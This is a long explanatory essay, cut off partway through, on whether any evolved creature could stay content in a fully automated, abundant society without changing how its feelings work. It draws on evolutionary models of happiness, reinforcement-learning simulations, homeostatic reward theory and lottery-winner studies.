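# Wireheading and Whether Any Creature Could Be Content in a Fully Automated, Abundant Society

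## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting directly on the machinery that produces it, instead of through the outcomes that machinery normally responds to. The standard example is a wire that carries current into the brain's pleasure circuits. Writers on the long-term future discuss wireheading as a temptation or a danger, and sometimes as an answer to an older problem about prosperity. If machines one day supply everything people need, will people be content, or would lasting contentment also require altering their feelings?

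The claim is that no creature natural selection could have produced would stay content in a fully automated, abundant society unless the way its feelings work were changed. For example, a woman born into such a society would have machines to grow and cook her food, maintain her house and treat her illnesses, and she would know that they will do so until she dies. Neither she nor anyone she knows would ever have had to work. According to the claim, she would still grow used to her circumstances and want something else, and she would keep doing so for as long as her feelings worked as they do now.

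### Terms

Abundance is the condition of her society: machines supply every material good and service, and nobody needs to work. This does not include things that machines cannot give everybody, such as first place. *Deep Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), describes a more extreme condition, a "post-instrumental" world in which no practical purpose calls for human effort. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book explains the difference through Bostrom's two grades of redundancy. People who have merely lost their occupations suffer "shallow redundancy". Under "deep redundancy" even private effort loses its point, because tiny robots could condition the body during sleep and brain editing could install knowledge without study. The woman in the abundant society must still run if she wants to be fit, which she would not need to do in a post-instrumental world. Bostrom adds that human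 nature becomes fully malleable in such a world, so his utopians could change their feelings if they liked. The dispute is over whether they would have to.

Contentment is a lasting state in which a creature feels good on balance and has no strong urge to change its situation. Both conditions are necessary, which rules out a gambler on a winning streak who feels splendid but can't leave the table, and a heavily sedated patient who has no urges but feels almost nothing. A contented creature can still be active, as when someone plays chess every afternoon without wishing for a different life.

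Contentment is easy to confuse with pleasure, life satisfaction and the satisfaction of a desire. Pleasure can be over in seconds. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of how their life is going as a whole, such as they might give in a survey, and it can differ from how they feel. *Happiness in the study of History*, a summary of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of happiness, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on parents, who put up with much drudgery in raising a child yet tend to call their children their main source of happiness. The satisfaction of a desire requires only that the world turn out as the creature wanted. A man who hopes that a friend abroad will recover gets what he wanted when the friend recovers, even if he never hears the news. The claim about abundance concerns feelings and urges, so evidence about life satisfaction or satisfied desires bears on it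 only indirectly.

A biologically realistic creature is one whose feelings and wants natural selection could have produced. This includes existing animals as well as species that might have evolved elsewhere or under other conditions. The claim covers every such creature, so one good counterexample would refute it. Examples of discontented humans or rats cannot establish it, however many there are, so defending it requires an argument from how natural selection works.

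### The argument

No published work seems to set out that argument in full. The version below combines parts that different authors have defended separately.

1. Feelings evolved as incentives. They reward a creature for doing what helped its ancestors to survive and reproduce, and they punish it for the opposite.
2. Incentives of this kind must keep adjusting to what the creature can still gain. A reward that stayed at full strength after the first success would give no reason to seek a second.
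3. Abundance changes the outcomes that a creature gets. It does not change the adjusting.
4. Therefore only a change to the feelings themselves can bring lasting contentment.

Many evolutionary psychologists hold that feelings are incentives. In *Well-Being, Self-Actualization, and Fundamental Motives*, Kenrick and Krems (2018) treat feelings of well-being as signals of progress towards adaptive goals. Economists have reached a related view using formal models. In *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2010) argue that natural selection may favour creatures that overestimate how good their choices will feel.

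The best-known illustration of the need to keep adjusting is a thought experiment in Harari's *Homo Deus*, in which a rare mutation leaves a squirrel in lasting bliss after a single nut. The squirrel stops looking for nuts and doesn't bother with mates, so the mutation dies with it. Its rivals, who feel hungry again five minutes after eating, leave the descendants. Harari argues that, for the same reason, good jobs, big houses and attractive partners seldom satisfy people for long.

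The phrase "could have produced" is also ambiguous, as the squirrel shows. Mutation produced the blissful squirrel, and selection then removed it. If any creature that can arise by mutation counts as biologically realistic, the squirrel is a counterexample, because it would have lived a long and happy life with machines to bring it nuts. The claim could be true only if the phrase is limited to traits that selection could have spread and kept.

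In *Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature* (2007), the Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven proposes a different account of evolved feelings. He treats them as a signal of fit, so that creatures that can choose tend to feel good in habitats that suit their adaptations and bad in habitats that do not. Kenrick and Krems write instead of *progress*. The two views predict different things for the woman whom machines provide for. Progress is a rate of change that falls to zero once she has everything, whereas fit is a level that can stay high for life, provided that abundance suits the kind of animal she is. If Veenhoven is right, a signal does not have to fade to be useful, and the second premise is false or at least much too general.

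Suppose, though, that the second premise is true. The conclusion still does not follow, and a little algebra shows where the gap is. Let *x* stand for the outcomes a creature gets, *r* for its reference point (the standard against which its feelings measure those outcomes) and *b* for its baseline mood, the level of feeling to which it returns when nothing in particular is happening. A simple rule for how it feels, *F*, is then

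*F* = *b* + *k*(*x* − *r*),

where *k* is a positive number that fixes how strongly it reacts. Put *b* and *k* at 1, and let both *x* and *r* start at 2, so that *F* is 1. Abundance now raises *x* to 10, and *F* jumps to 9. If the reference point closes half of the remaining gap each year, *F* falls to 5 after one year, then 3, then 2, and it creeps back towards 1. This fading is hedonic adaptation. The numbers are invented, but any rule in which *r* eventually catches up with *x* ends in the same place, at *b*.

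So the three premises show, at most, that the woman will end up no happier than her baseline. If that baseline is mildly pleasant and she has no strong urge to change anything, she is content in abundance, although abundance did not make her content. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that natural selection would never leave a creature with such a comfortable baseline.

The squirrel example supports this extra premise less than it seems to, because it only shows what happens to an animal whose bliss stops all searching. A squirrel that felt fairly well most of the time but still got hungry every few hours would be at no disadvantage to its rivals. In an abundant society, a machine would bring it a nut soon after it got hungry, and such brief hunger is hardly a strong urge to change its situation.

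### Three readings

People who say that "abundance will not make us happy" can mean at least three different things by it.

The weak reading is that abundance alone does not raise the long-run contentment of an evolved creature. The three premises, if true, directly support this reading. It is compatible with everyone already being content, and it would be false if abundance alone made some evolved creature feel lastingly better.

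On the middle reading, no evolved creature can be content in abundance unless something alters its feelings. This is the reading that would make wireheading, or something like it, necessary for contentment in a fully automated society. It depends on the extra premise about resting states.

The strong reading is that no possible creature can be content in abundance, whatever its origin. *Can We Hack Hedonic Treadmills*, an online essay, comes close to it. According to the essay, every intelligent being so far has shown diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further slice of cake adds less than the last, and this pulls happiness back to its baseline. The essay then raises the question of whether artificial minds would be bound by the same constraint. The inference from diminishing marginal utility to a return to baseline seems mistaken. Diminishing marginal utility implies a plateau,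 where more plenty adds nothing, and a creature could stay on a high plateau for ever. A return to baseline requires a moving reference point, which is a separate mechanism. Besides, the only intelligent beings whose feelings could support the generalisation are products of natural selection, and they cannot show what a designed mind would have to be like.

The strong reading also conflicts with the remedy that usually accompanies this kind of argument, which is to alter people's feelings. A person with altered feelings is still a possible creature, so if no possible creature can be content in abundance, the remedy will not work either. Anyone who recommends it has to give up the strong reading.

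### Two senses of hedonic manipulation

The middle reading depends on what "alters" means, and the literature is inconsistent on this. Tomasik (2014) uses "wirehead" for organisms that fake their own reward signals, and suggests that evolution tends to produce agents that avoid doing so. Others use the word much more broadly. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, include new chemicals, electricity, electromagnetic fields, and the tricks that games and social networks use to hold attention, and for the future they add genetic changes, nanorobots and AI systems. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay defending the idea, applies the word to any beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time.

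The philosopher David Pearce, who has argued since the 1990s for abolishing suffering by biological means, regards this loose usage as a serious confusion. *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026) distinguishes direct electrical reward from a genetic change that raises the set-point around which mood fluctuates. The electrode bypasses the ordinary workings of the mind. A higher set-point, he argues, would improve the background of experience and leave thought, relationships and varied motives in place. His prediction about what would survive the change is open to question, but the distinction is sound. In the formula above, the electrode adds to *F* regardless of the creature's outcomes, while Pearce's proposal raises *b*.

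This report uses "hedonic manipulation" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means stimulating the reward system directly, with electric current or drugs. In the broad sense, it means any deliberate change to how a creature comes to feel good or bad. The broad sense includes gene editing and antidepressants, and probably also meditation and an upbringing that teaches children to enjoy leisure.

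If "manipulation" is defined broadly, the middle reading becomes very hard to refute. When a community has lived in plenty for three generations and its members are plainly content, a defender of the claim can still reply that their parents and teachers manipulated them by shaping their feelings. Since everyone has had some upbringing, this reply is always available. Pearce points out that genes already fix the set-point for mood and that nobody chooses their own. If that also counts as manipulation, the middle reading amounts to the claim that a creature is content in abundance only if something has given it feelings that allow it to be. This is trivially true of any creature, and it gives nobody a reason to stimulate their brain with an electrode.

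Taken narrowly, the claim is substantive and quite vulnerable to counterexamples. A single person who lived contentedly in plenty for decades, with no stimulation of the reward system, would refute it. So would one of the genetically cheerful descendants Pearce envisions. Natural variation may be enough to refute it too. People differ in their baseline mood, partly for genetic reasons, and those with a high baseline have it without deliberate intervention. They are therefore a problem for the broad sense as well, as long as its definition includes the word "deliberate".

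Harari makes this claim more cautiously than his squirrel example might suggest. As *Happiness in the study of History* summarises his argument, if biologists are right that biochemistry governs happiness, then perhaps the only historical development of real significance is the growing power to manipulate that biochemistry. He then cites Kahneman's findings about parents as a reason to doubt that biochemistry fully explains happiness.

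### Hobbes, Schopenhauer and Keynes

The complaint that satisfaction does not last is much older than the theory of evolution. Time's *Dancing to Evolution's Tune* finds it in Buddhist teaching, in the Bhagavad Gita and in Ecclesiastes, which says that all human toil is for the mouth "and yet the appetite is not satisfied". Three later authors matter more here because each gave a reason why satisfaction does not last, and their reasons lead to different readings of the claim.

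In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denied that there is any final good that would leave a living person with nothing more to want. He wrote that felicity is "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another". He also described a restless desire for power that ends only in death, but he attributed it partly to insecurity, because people cannot be sure of keeping their present means to live well unless they acquire more. Guaranteed abundance would remove much of that insecurity, so Hobbes supports the claim less firmly than his famous phrase suggests.

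Arthur Schopenhauer thought the trouble lies in willing itself. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he compared life to a pendulum swinging between the pain of want and the boredom that follows as soon as want is satisfied. He applied this idea to abundance in an 1851 essay. He imagined people moved to a land where everything grows by itself and pigeons fly about ready roasted, and he predicted that some would die of boredom or hang themselves, while others would fight and kill one another. This anticipates the middle reading, or something stronger. The only escape he allowed was to quiet the will, which changes the creature rather than its supplies.

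In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that within a century, barring major wars and large population growth, living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher, and that fifteen hours of work a week might be enough. He thought that nature had fitted human impulses to the struggle for subsistence and that mankind would lose "its traditional purpose" once the struggle ended. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He also thought that the needs people feel only because they want to be above their fellows might well be insatiable. He dreaded the adjustment, because ordinary people would have to discard habits and instincts bred into them over countless generations, but he believed that they could learn in time to live "wisely and agreeably and well". Keynes accepted the middle reading if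 that learning counts as hedonic manipulation, but rejected it if only the direct stimulation of reward counts.

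## Why evolved feelings follow a moving standard

The argument's second premise was that evolved incentives must keep adjusting, so a creature's reference point eventually catches up with its outcomes. The journalist Robert Wright gave the popular explanation in Time, writing that happiness is "designed to evaporate" because a hunter who stayed permanently elated after one display of courage would slowly lose standing to more restless rivals.

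This repeats the argument of Harari's squirrel, and it also rules out only a bliss that ends striving. Some economists give a different reason, which does not assume that happy creatures grow lazy. A creature that compares its options by how good they feel has limited sensitivity to differences in feeling. A moving standard concentrates that sensitivity on the options the creature faces.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

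Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, imagine a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. The forager can see things that could not have been built into an instinct, such as which trees are bearing today and where the dangers are, and picks a course of action. The yield, *y*, is the average yield of that action plus a random amount that is as likely to be positive as negative. Because the best action depends on what the forager sees, selection cannot usefully fix the action, but it can fix how each yield feels. Rayo and Becker call this feeling *V*(*y*), and the forager takes the action with the highest expected *V*.

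They compare natural selection to an employer who cannot watch the worker and so has to choose a bonus scheme. The comparison is shorthand for the result of long trial and error, in which creatures whose *V* leads them to more fruit leave more descendants.

Without further limits, any *V* that rises with the yield would work, because more fruit would always feel at least slightly better. Rayo and Becker add two limits. First, a body can produce only so much emotion, so *V* has a floor and a ceiling, which they label 0 and 1. Second, the forager cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by no more than a threshold, ε, so it picks at random among all the actions within ε of the best.

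The *V* that selection favours is the one that makes this group of indistinguishable actions as small as possible. To find it, take the best action and the worst action that the forager still confuses with it, and write *f*₁(*y*) and *f*₂(*y*) for the probability densities of each yield under the two. The difference in expected happiness between them is

∫ *V*(*y*) [*f*₁(*y*) − *f*₂(*y*)] d*y*.

*V* must stay between 0 and 1, so this difference is largest when *V* is 1 wherever the bracket is positive (yields likelier under the best action) and 0 wherever it is negative (yields likelier under its rival). The two curves have the same shape and cross only once, so the bracket changes sign only once. The best *V* is therefore a single step, with complete unhappiness below the crossing point and complete happiness above it.

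The crossing point lies between the average yields of the two actions. As ε shrinks, the worst action that the forager still confuses with the best one gets closer to it, so the step moves toward the best action's average yield. In the limit, the forager feels as good as it can when its yield is at least that average, and as bad as it can when its yield is lower.

An invented example shows how much the step helps. Suppose the best action yields 10 pieces of fruit on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the forager cannot detect differences in average happiness of ε = 0.05 or less. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at a hundred pieces, the forager could not tell the best action from one that yields five pieces fewer, because the two would differ in happiness by only 0.05. With the step in the right place and the same sensitivity, it confuses the best action only with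 those that yield up to about a quarter of a piece less, which makes its comparisons about twenty times finer.

But the step has to be in the right place. Suppose the land becomes richer, so that the best patch now yields 30 and a poor one 20, while the step stays at 10. Both patches now yield more than 10 almost every time, so both feel wonderful and the forager cannot tell which is better.

Rayo and Becker illustrate this with two analogies, which they take from Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein and from the economist Arthur Robson. One is the eye, whose pupil opens in the dark so that small differences in brightness become visible. The other is a voltmeter with a hundred marks on its dial. If the dial covers 1,000 volts, the difference between 1.5 and 1.6 volts is too small to read, but switching the range to 2 volts makes that difference five marks wide.

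### How the standard moves

A forager's prospects change with the seasons and with its own skill, so the best reference point is the best available forecast of what a good choice will yield. In the simplest case, conditions drift at random from day to day, so yesterday's yield is the best forecast of today's, and the forager is happy if today's is higher. Because it always chooses as well as it can, the difference depends only on luck, and its expected happiness is the same every day however rich the land has become. When past conditions affect yields for longer, the best forecast is an average over many past days, and habituation takes longer. In the published version of their paper, Rayo and Becker (2007) describe the result as a volatile happiness that always returns to its long-run mean.

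A slower rule makes the process easier to follow. Let the forager's daily yield average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and let its reference point also be 10, so that half its days are happy. The average then jumps to 30, and the reference point closes half of the remaining gap each day. (Rayo and Becker do not derive this particular speed.)

| Day after the jump | Reference point | Chance of a happy day |
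|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 25 | 99% |
| 4 | 27.5 | 89% |
| 5 | 28.75 | 73% |
| 6 | 29.375 | 62% |
| 7 | 29.69 | 56% |

After that, the chance falls back to half. In total, the threefold harvest gives the forager about 2.4 extra happy days over the rest of its life.

Other foragers' yields also help with forecasting. If everyone did well today, the weather is a more likely explanation than good judgement, so the gap between a forager's yield and the group's average is a better measure of its choices than its yield alone. Rayo and Becker can therefore derive comparison with peers without assuming that rank has value in itself. When they combine it with habit, the reference point becomes the forager's own past yields plus the group's present yield minus the group's past yields. Creatures therefore get used to others' fortunes as well as their own. If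 a forager's neighbours suddenly and permanently become richer, it feels worse for a while and then recovers, although it is still poorer than they are.

The scheme works best if the creature does not anticipate the adjustment. Robson and Samuelson (2009) explain why with a two-period model in *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, an earlier draft of their paper on overestimated choices. What a creature achieves in the first period, such as health or status, changes what it should aim for in the second, so its standard has to move. If the creature anticipated this, it would make worse choices in the first period. Selection therefore favours feelings about the future that leave the adjustment out. Their example is that people who think of moving to California expect to be much happier there, though Californians are no happier than anyone else.

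Rayo and Becker consider what would happen if a creature understood its own habits. If its standard followed only its past yields, it might gain by holding back today to enjoy a lower standard tomorrow. It would gain nothing by holding back if the standard instead followed what it knew it could have achieved.

People who expect lasting bliss from a fully automated society are therefore probably making the same mistake as in the California example. But the Californians in that example are no less happy than other people, and people can still be content after the bliss they predicted fails to last.

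### What full automation takes away

The forager's choices matter and its yields vary. In the abundant society neither may be true, at least for food, housing and medicine.

If machines deliver the same supplies whatever the woman does, all her actions have the same expected yield, and so the same expected happiness, wherever her reference point is. Her feelings then can't help her choose between actions. This gives her no immediate relief, because she inherited those feelings from ancestors who had to forage. Rayo and Becker similarly say that their model applies to modern people only so far as ancestral adaptations persist. But equal yields do affect the claim about every biologically realistic creature. If a species with feelings had lived for a very long time on a food supply it could not influence, as tapeworms do, selection would not have favored a moving standard for food for this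 reason. The species might still need one for whatever it did have to choose, such as a mate.

A steady supply also changes how often the creature is happy. Suppose machines deliver exactly 30 pieces of fruit every day, and the reference point still closes half the gap each day. The reference point approaches 30 but never reaches it, so each delivery slightly exceeds it and, with a step-shaped *V*, the creature is happy every day. This isn't a prediction, because the derivation assumes that yields vary, and no real creature could go from misery to joy over a tiny difference in fruit. It does show that the figure of one happy day in two came from luck, which automation would largely remove.

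Rayo and Becker also have a smoother version of their model, which gives a more believable answer. It replaces the floor and ceiling with a neutral level of happiness at which the body functions best, and larger departures from that level do more harm. Happiness then rises gradually as the yield passes the reference point. Under a perfectly steady supply, the yield and the reference point become equal, and the woman stays at the neutral level for good. Rayo and Becker suggest that this might be the level that burns the fewest calories or is best for health.

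The derivation does not show whether the neutral level feels good, or whether the average in the original version does. The numbers 0 and 1 are labels for the two ends of a range. A creature that spends half its days at each end averages one half, which could be dreary or mildly pleasant, because adding a constant to its happiness at every yield would not change any of its choices. In the analogy with the eye, a sunlit room looks normal rather than gloomy once the eyes have adjusted to it.

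The model supports the weak reading of the claim but not the middle one, because it does not show that the long-run state is bad. It may also count slightly against the weak reading, because a forager that feels as bad as it can every other day is hardly content, and a steady supply would prevent those days.

### Agents that learn by comparing

Limited perception is not the only possible reason for a moving standard. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether such a standard also helps a creature to learn. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries out actions, receives a number as its reward and gradually learns which actions pay. They separated the objective reward, which here is food and stands for what selection favours, from the subjective reward, the signal from which the agent actually learns. The subjective reward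 was

*w*₁ · Objective + *w*₂ · Expect + *w*₃ · Compare.

Objective is the food reward just received. Expect is that reward minus the agent's current estimate of what the action is worth, so it fades as the agent learns. Compare is the reward minus an aspiration level, which the experimenters chose. They tried 1,330 combinations of weights on these three terms, together with a range of aspiration levels, and looked for the combination that led the agent to gather the most food across a hundred versions of each environment.

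The environments were small grids with walls, poisonous cells and traps that were hard to escape. One cell held food, and the agent earned one point for each step it spent there. The table gives the average lifetime food total for the best agent of each kind.

| Environment | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid; the agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
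| 7 × 7 grid; the agent lands in a random cell after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7 grid; the food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13 grid; the agent lands in a random cell after each meal | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that comparing agents learn faster, but their main measure was the total food gathered, not learning speed. When the food stayed put, the best comparing agents gathered about 1.6 times as much as agents that learned from food alone and had equally long lifetimes. They gathered twice as much when they had to keep finding their way back to the food, and 3.4 times as much when it moved.

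A corridor of four cells with food at the far end shows why. The comparing agent has an aspiration of 0.95. The first cell is empty, so the agent gets a subjective reward of −0.95 there and lowers the cell's value below zero. The next cell is untried and still has a value of zero, so the agent moves on and soon reaches the food. An agent that learns from food alone gives every empty cell a value of zero and wanders back and forth until it finds the food by accident.

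Agents that make comparisons also give up sooner when the food moves away. After long experience, the agent that learns from food alone values the food cell at 100 and stays there long after the food has gone. The agent that subtracts both aspiration and expectation settles on a value of 1.04, and it leaves after a few disappointments.

Dubey and colleagues assume, for the sake of the exercise, that an agent's happiness at any moment equals its subjective reward. On that assumption, the agents that gathered the most food tended to be moderately unhappy over their lives. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but gathered little food. For example, an agent with an aspiration of −0.1 is pleased with every empty cell, so it will most likely never discover the food.

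This result shows how good life feels on average, which the Rayo and Becker model could not show, and it seems to favour the middle reading. But in the corridor, the comparing agent is unhappy only while it searches for the food. Once it reaches the food, it stays there for the rest of its life and gets a small positive reward of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 at every step. In the environment where agents had to keep returning to the food, the comparing agent also started out unhappy and became happier once it had learned a good route. Life in the abundant society is presumably more like having reached the food than like searching for it.

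In the slot-machine experiments, the agent chose repeatedly among ten machines, the best of which gave an average reward of 1. The best fixed aspiration was 3.5, far above what any machine could deliver for long, so the most successful agent of this type was disappointed for life. Algebra shows that this disappointment was unnecessary, because an agent whose feelings matched its rewards exactly would make the same choices if it began by overestimating every untried machine at 3.5. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison does not in general reduce to optimistic starting estimates, but it does with a fixed aspiration and these machines. A standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty did better still, with a total of 4,876 against 4,649, although the agents that used comparison beat it after a sudden change in the machines.

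There were also environments in which comparison did harm or no good:

- On the large grid, the agent that only compared sometimes developed an aversion to food. In a simplified version, each meal sent it back to the start, where it kept being disappointed, and it came to avoid the meal that sent it there. From the cell next to the food, it took three steps to get there instead of one. Adding Expect cured this, because an agent that expects the start to be bad is pleasantly surprised when nothing happens.
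- When all ten machines paid nearly the same, comparison brought no extra reward and left the agents dissatisfied. A society full of excellent and nearly equivalent options might have this effect on people who go on comparing them.
- When the payoffs drifted constantly, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration at every step. The agent with rising aspirations earned more than the others and felt steadily worse.

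Dubey and colleagues conclude that people should aim high to escape bad circumstances and then lower their aspirations once circumstances are good. They also mention a higher-level process that could keep an agent's happiness up after its performance reaches some threshold, but they did not simulate one. Natural selection could presumably produce such a process as well as a designer could.

*Between Pleasure and Contentment* (Gao and Edelman, 2016) used a process closer to natural selection. On a simulated map were 400 foragers that could not learn and that differed in how their happiness worked. At the end of each generation, the most successful half left offspring with the same traits. A forager's motivation combined its momentary happiness with a longer-term kind, which averaged past happiness and also reacted to its ups and downs.

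Foragers motivated mainly by long-term happiness took over where food was scarce, while those motivated by momentary happiness took over where it was plentiful. Comparing themselves with others also helped foragers when food was scarce and hurt them when it was plentiful. (Gao and Edelman say the reverse in their abstract, but their experiment and list of findings show this.) If this pattern held for real animals, humans in an abundant society would still have the habit of comparison they inherited from harder times, though it would be least useful there.

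These simulations bear on whether selection could leave a creature with a comfortable baseline. The happier foragers, those whose motivation rose above its own recent average, went farther from home, whereas the squirrel thought experiment assumes that happiness makes a creature lazy. Gao and Edelman also set foragers whose long-term happiness reacted four times as strongly to good turns as to bad ones against foragers with the opposite bias. The optimists won on all four maps, from scarce to abundant, and lost only when 70 per cent of the items on the map were poisonous. The model is crude, and Gao and Edelman had to search by hand for settings that avoided mass extinction, so the result is only a hint that selection can favour a bias towards feeling good.

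### Happiness as surprise

If the reference point is always the best available forecast, then happiness amounts to doing better than forecast. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn this into a definition:

happiness = reward + γ · (new estimate of the future) − (old estimate of the future),

where the estimates are of total reward still to come and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers in reinforcement learning know this quantity as the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates. The definition covers both a better reward than expected and good news about later rewards. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, the news is terrible, and so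 she is unhappy.

Under this definition, an agent is happy only when it is lucky or has been too pessimistic. Once it knows its world, it is no longer too pessimistic, and luck averages out, so its expected happiness is zero. If the world is also free of chance, the agent's happiness is exactly zero at every moment. A well-run abundant society would come close to this. Suppose machines give the woman a reward of 1 each day and γ is 0.9. The future is then worth 10 to her, and her happiness each day is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.

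This result may be less bleak than it looks, because Daswani and Leike distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they identify with the reward itself. The woman's pleasure stays at 1 every day. She enjoys her breakfast without being surprised by it. That could well be enough for contentment, which does not require surprise.

It remains unclear whether human happiness is surprise. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from a smartphone game in which more than 18,000 people gambled for points and reported how happy they were. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, compared with 0.59 for a rival model that added up recent rewards. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so surprise was almost the same as reward. They also concede that the definition does not explain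 why some people are lastingly happier than others, which is the fact about baselines that the middle reading would most need to explain.

They note that an agent could be happy at every step if its estimate of the future stayed low whatever it experienced. In an ordinary environment this is ruinous, because the agent has no reason to look for anything better and takes no sensible actions. Where machines take those actions for it, the harm would be much smaller.

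*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) instead uses surprise to explain how a creature chooses its goals. Its agent prefers goals from which it expects positive surprises. Goals that are too easy or impossible to reach offer none. Once the agent has mastered a goal, it can predict the reward perfectly, so it expects no surprise and the goal stops being attractive. Gershman gives the example of someone who has solved a maze and has no interest in standing at the exit and reliving the victory.

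Gershman proposes this rule partly to avoid what he calls "perpetual bliss", since an agent that can choose its own rewards might make every state infinitely rewarding. He argues that such an agent would die early because it would enjoy falling off cliffs or being eaten. He is right about bliss that stays the same in all circumstances, but a creature that felt reasonably well on level ground and terrified at the edge of a cliff would be quite safe.

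The pure version of Gershman's rule fits people who are always after the next thing. He also describes a mixed version that splits the weight between surprise and the goal's value, so a mastered goal stays somewhat attractive. If value has a weight of 0.3 and the goal is worth 10, a value of 3 remains once the surprise is gone. Gershman suggests that people may differ in this weight. If they do, and if the weight governs feelings as well as the choice of goals, some people would go on enjoying what they already have much more than others would. He presents the theory as unfinished, with its parameters and its fit to human choices still to be tested.

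### A standard that stays where it is

All of these models except Gao and Edelman's subtract from each reward something that tracks or exceeds what the creature can get. Much of an animal's body works differently. Its needs for water, warmth and salt have set points that do not rise when supplies improve. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built a theory of reward on this fact in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They call the distance between a creature's internal state and its set point its drive, and they define reward as a reduction in drive:

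reward = drive before − drive after.

In a simple version with one need, suppose the set point for water is 100 units and a thirsty animal has 70. A drink of 20 units reduces the drive from 30 to 10, so the reward is 20. If the animal takes the same drink at 100 units, it ends up 20 units over, and the reward is −20. Water stops being rewarding because the animal has had enough, not because its set point has changed.

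Such an animal would lose reward overall by letting itself get thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. It loses 30 in reward when it goes from 100 units to 70. Drinking its way back gains 30, but later, and if later rewards count for nine tenths as much, that gain is worth only 27, leaving a net loss of 3. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, when later rewards count for less, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point.

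Machines could hold the animal at its set point for life by giving it water before it was thirsty and warmth before it was cold. Its drive would then stay at zero, and with no drive to reduce, it would get no reward. This leaves open whether the animal would be content.

An animal at its set point would certainly meet half of the definition, because without any drive it has no urge to change its situation. The other half depends on which quantity in the model corresponds to feeling. If feeling follows reward, the animal feels nothing in particular, like the heavily sedated patient in the first section. If feeling follows the drive, so that distance from the set point hurts, the animal feels as good as these needs allow. In the notation used earlier, its feeling would be *b* minus its drive, which at the set point is just *b*, the baseline mood. The mathematics is the same on either interpretation.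 Common experience suggests that both contain some truth, since the first drink after a long walk is a keener pleasure than not being thirsty, yet few people who are warm, fed and rested would say they feel nothing.

The homeostatic model is therefore the most serious theoretical objection to the second premise. It describes incentives that natural selection produced, that guide behaviour well, and that a finite supply satisfies completely. These incentives also fit Veenhoven's idea that feelings signal how well a habitat suits an animal. If all of a creature's wants worked like thirst and its baseline mood was mildly pleasant, it would be content in abundance without any change to its feelings.

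Few animals can be quite like that, because selection also has to reward mating, exploring and outdoing rivals, which have no obvious level beyond which more would harm the animal. Some human wants probably have a set point, while others have a standard that moves. The theory cannot determine the proportion of each, or how far the moving standards move, so these have to be measured in people and animals whose circumstances have lastingly improved.

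## How far people and other animals get used to plenty

Lottery winners come closer than most people to the situation of the woman in the abundant society, because luck has lastingly improved what they can have. In the well-known study *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 controls from the same areas who had won nothing, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

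The accident victims' ratings were almost a full point below the controls', yet many writers have read this study as proof that people adapt to anything. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022), for instance, summarises it as finding that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness, which the victims' ratings contradict. The winners' ratings are consistent with that summary, but also with several other explanations.

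One reason is that the sample was small. With 22 people in each group, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread) can easily arise by chance. A study this small would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference were at least about 0.85 standard deviations.

The other reason is that Brickman and colleagues spoke to the winners only once, after the win. Adaptation is a rise in happiness followed by a fall, which a single rating can't show. The winners may have been overjoyed and then got used to the money, may have gained no happiness from the start, or may have begun less happy than their neighbours and risen to 4.00 for good. The researchers asked about happiness before the win, but they had to rely on the winners' memories.

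### Swedish winners, years later

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, used a much larger sample and a design close to a randomised experiment, because only chance decided who won more within each group they compared. In one Swedish lottery, they matched each winner of a large prize with four players of the same sex and year of birth who had held the same number of tickets in the same draw. In two others, they compared winners of large prizes with winners of small ones under the same rules.

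Sweden's statistics office mailed the questionnaire in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draws, with a covering letter that did not mention lotteries. The 3,362 responses came from players who had won $277 million in total. The table gives the estimated effect of each $100,000 won, after tax, in standard deviations. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Effect of $100,000 | 95% range |
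|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
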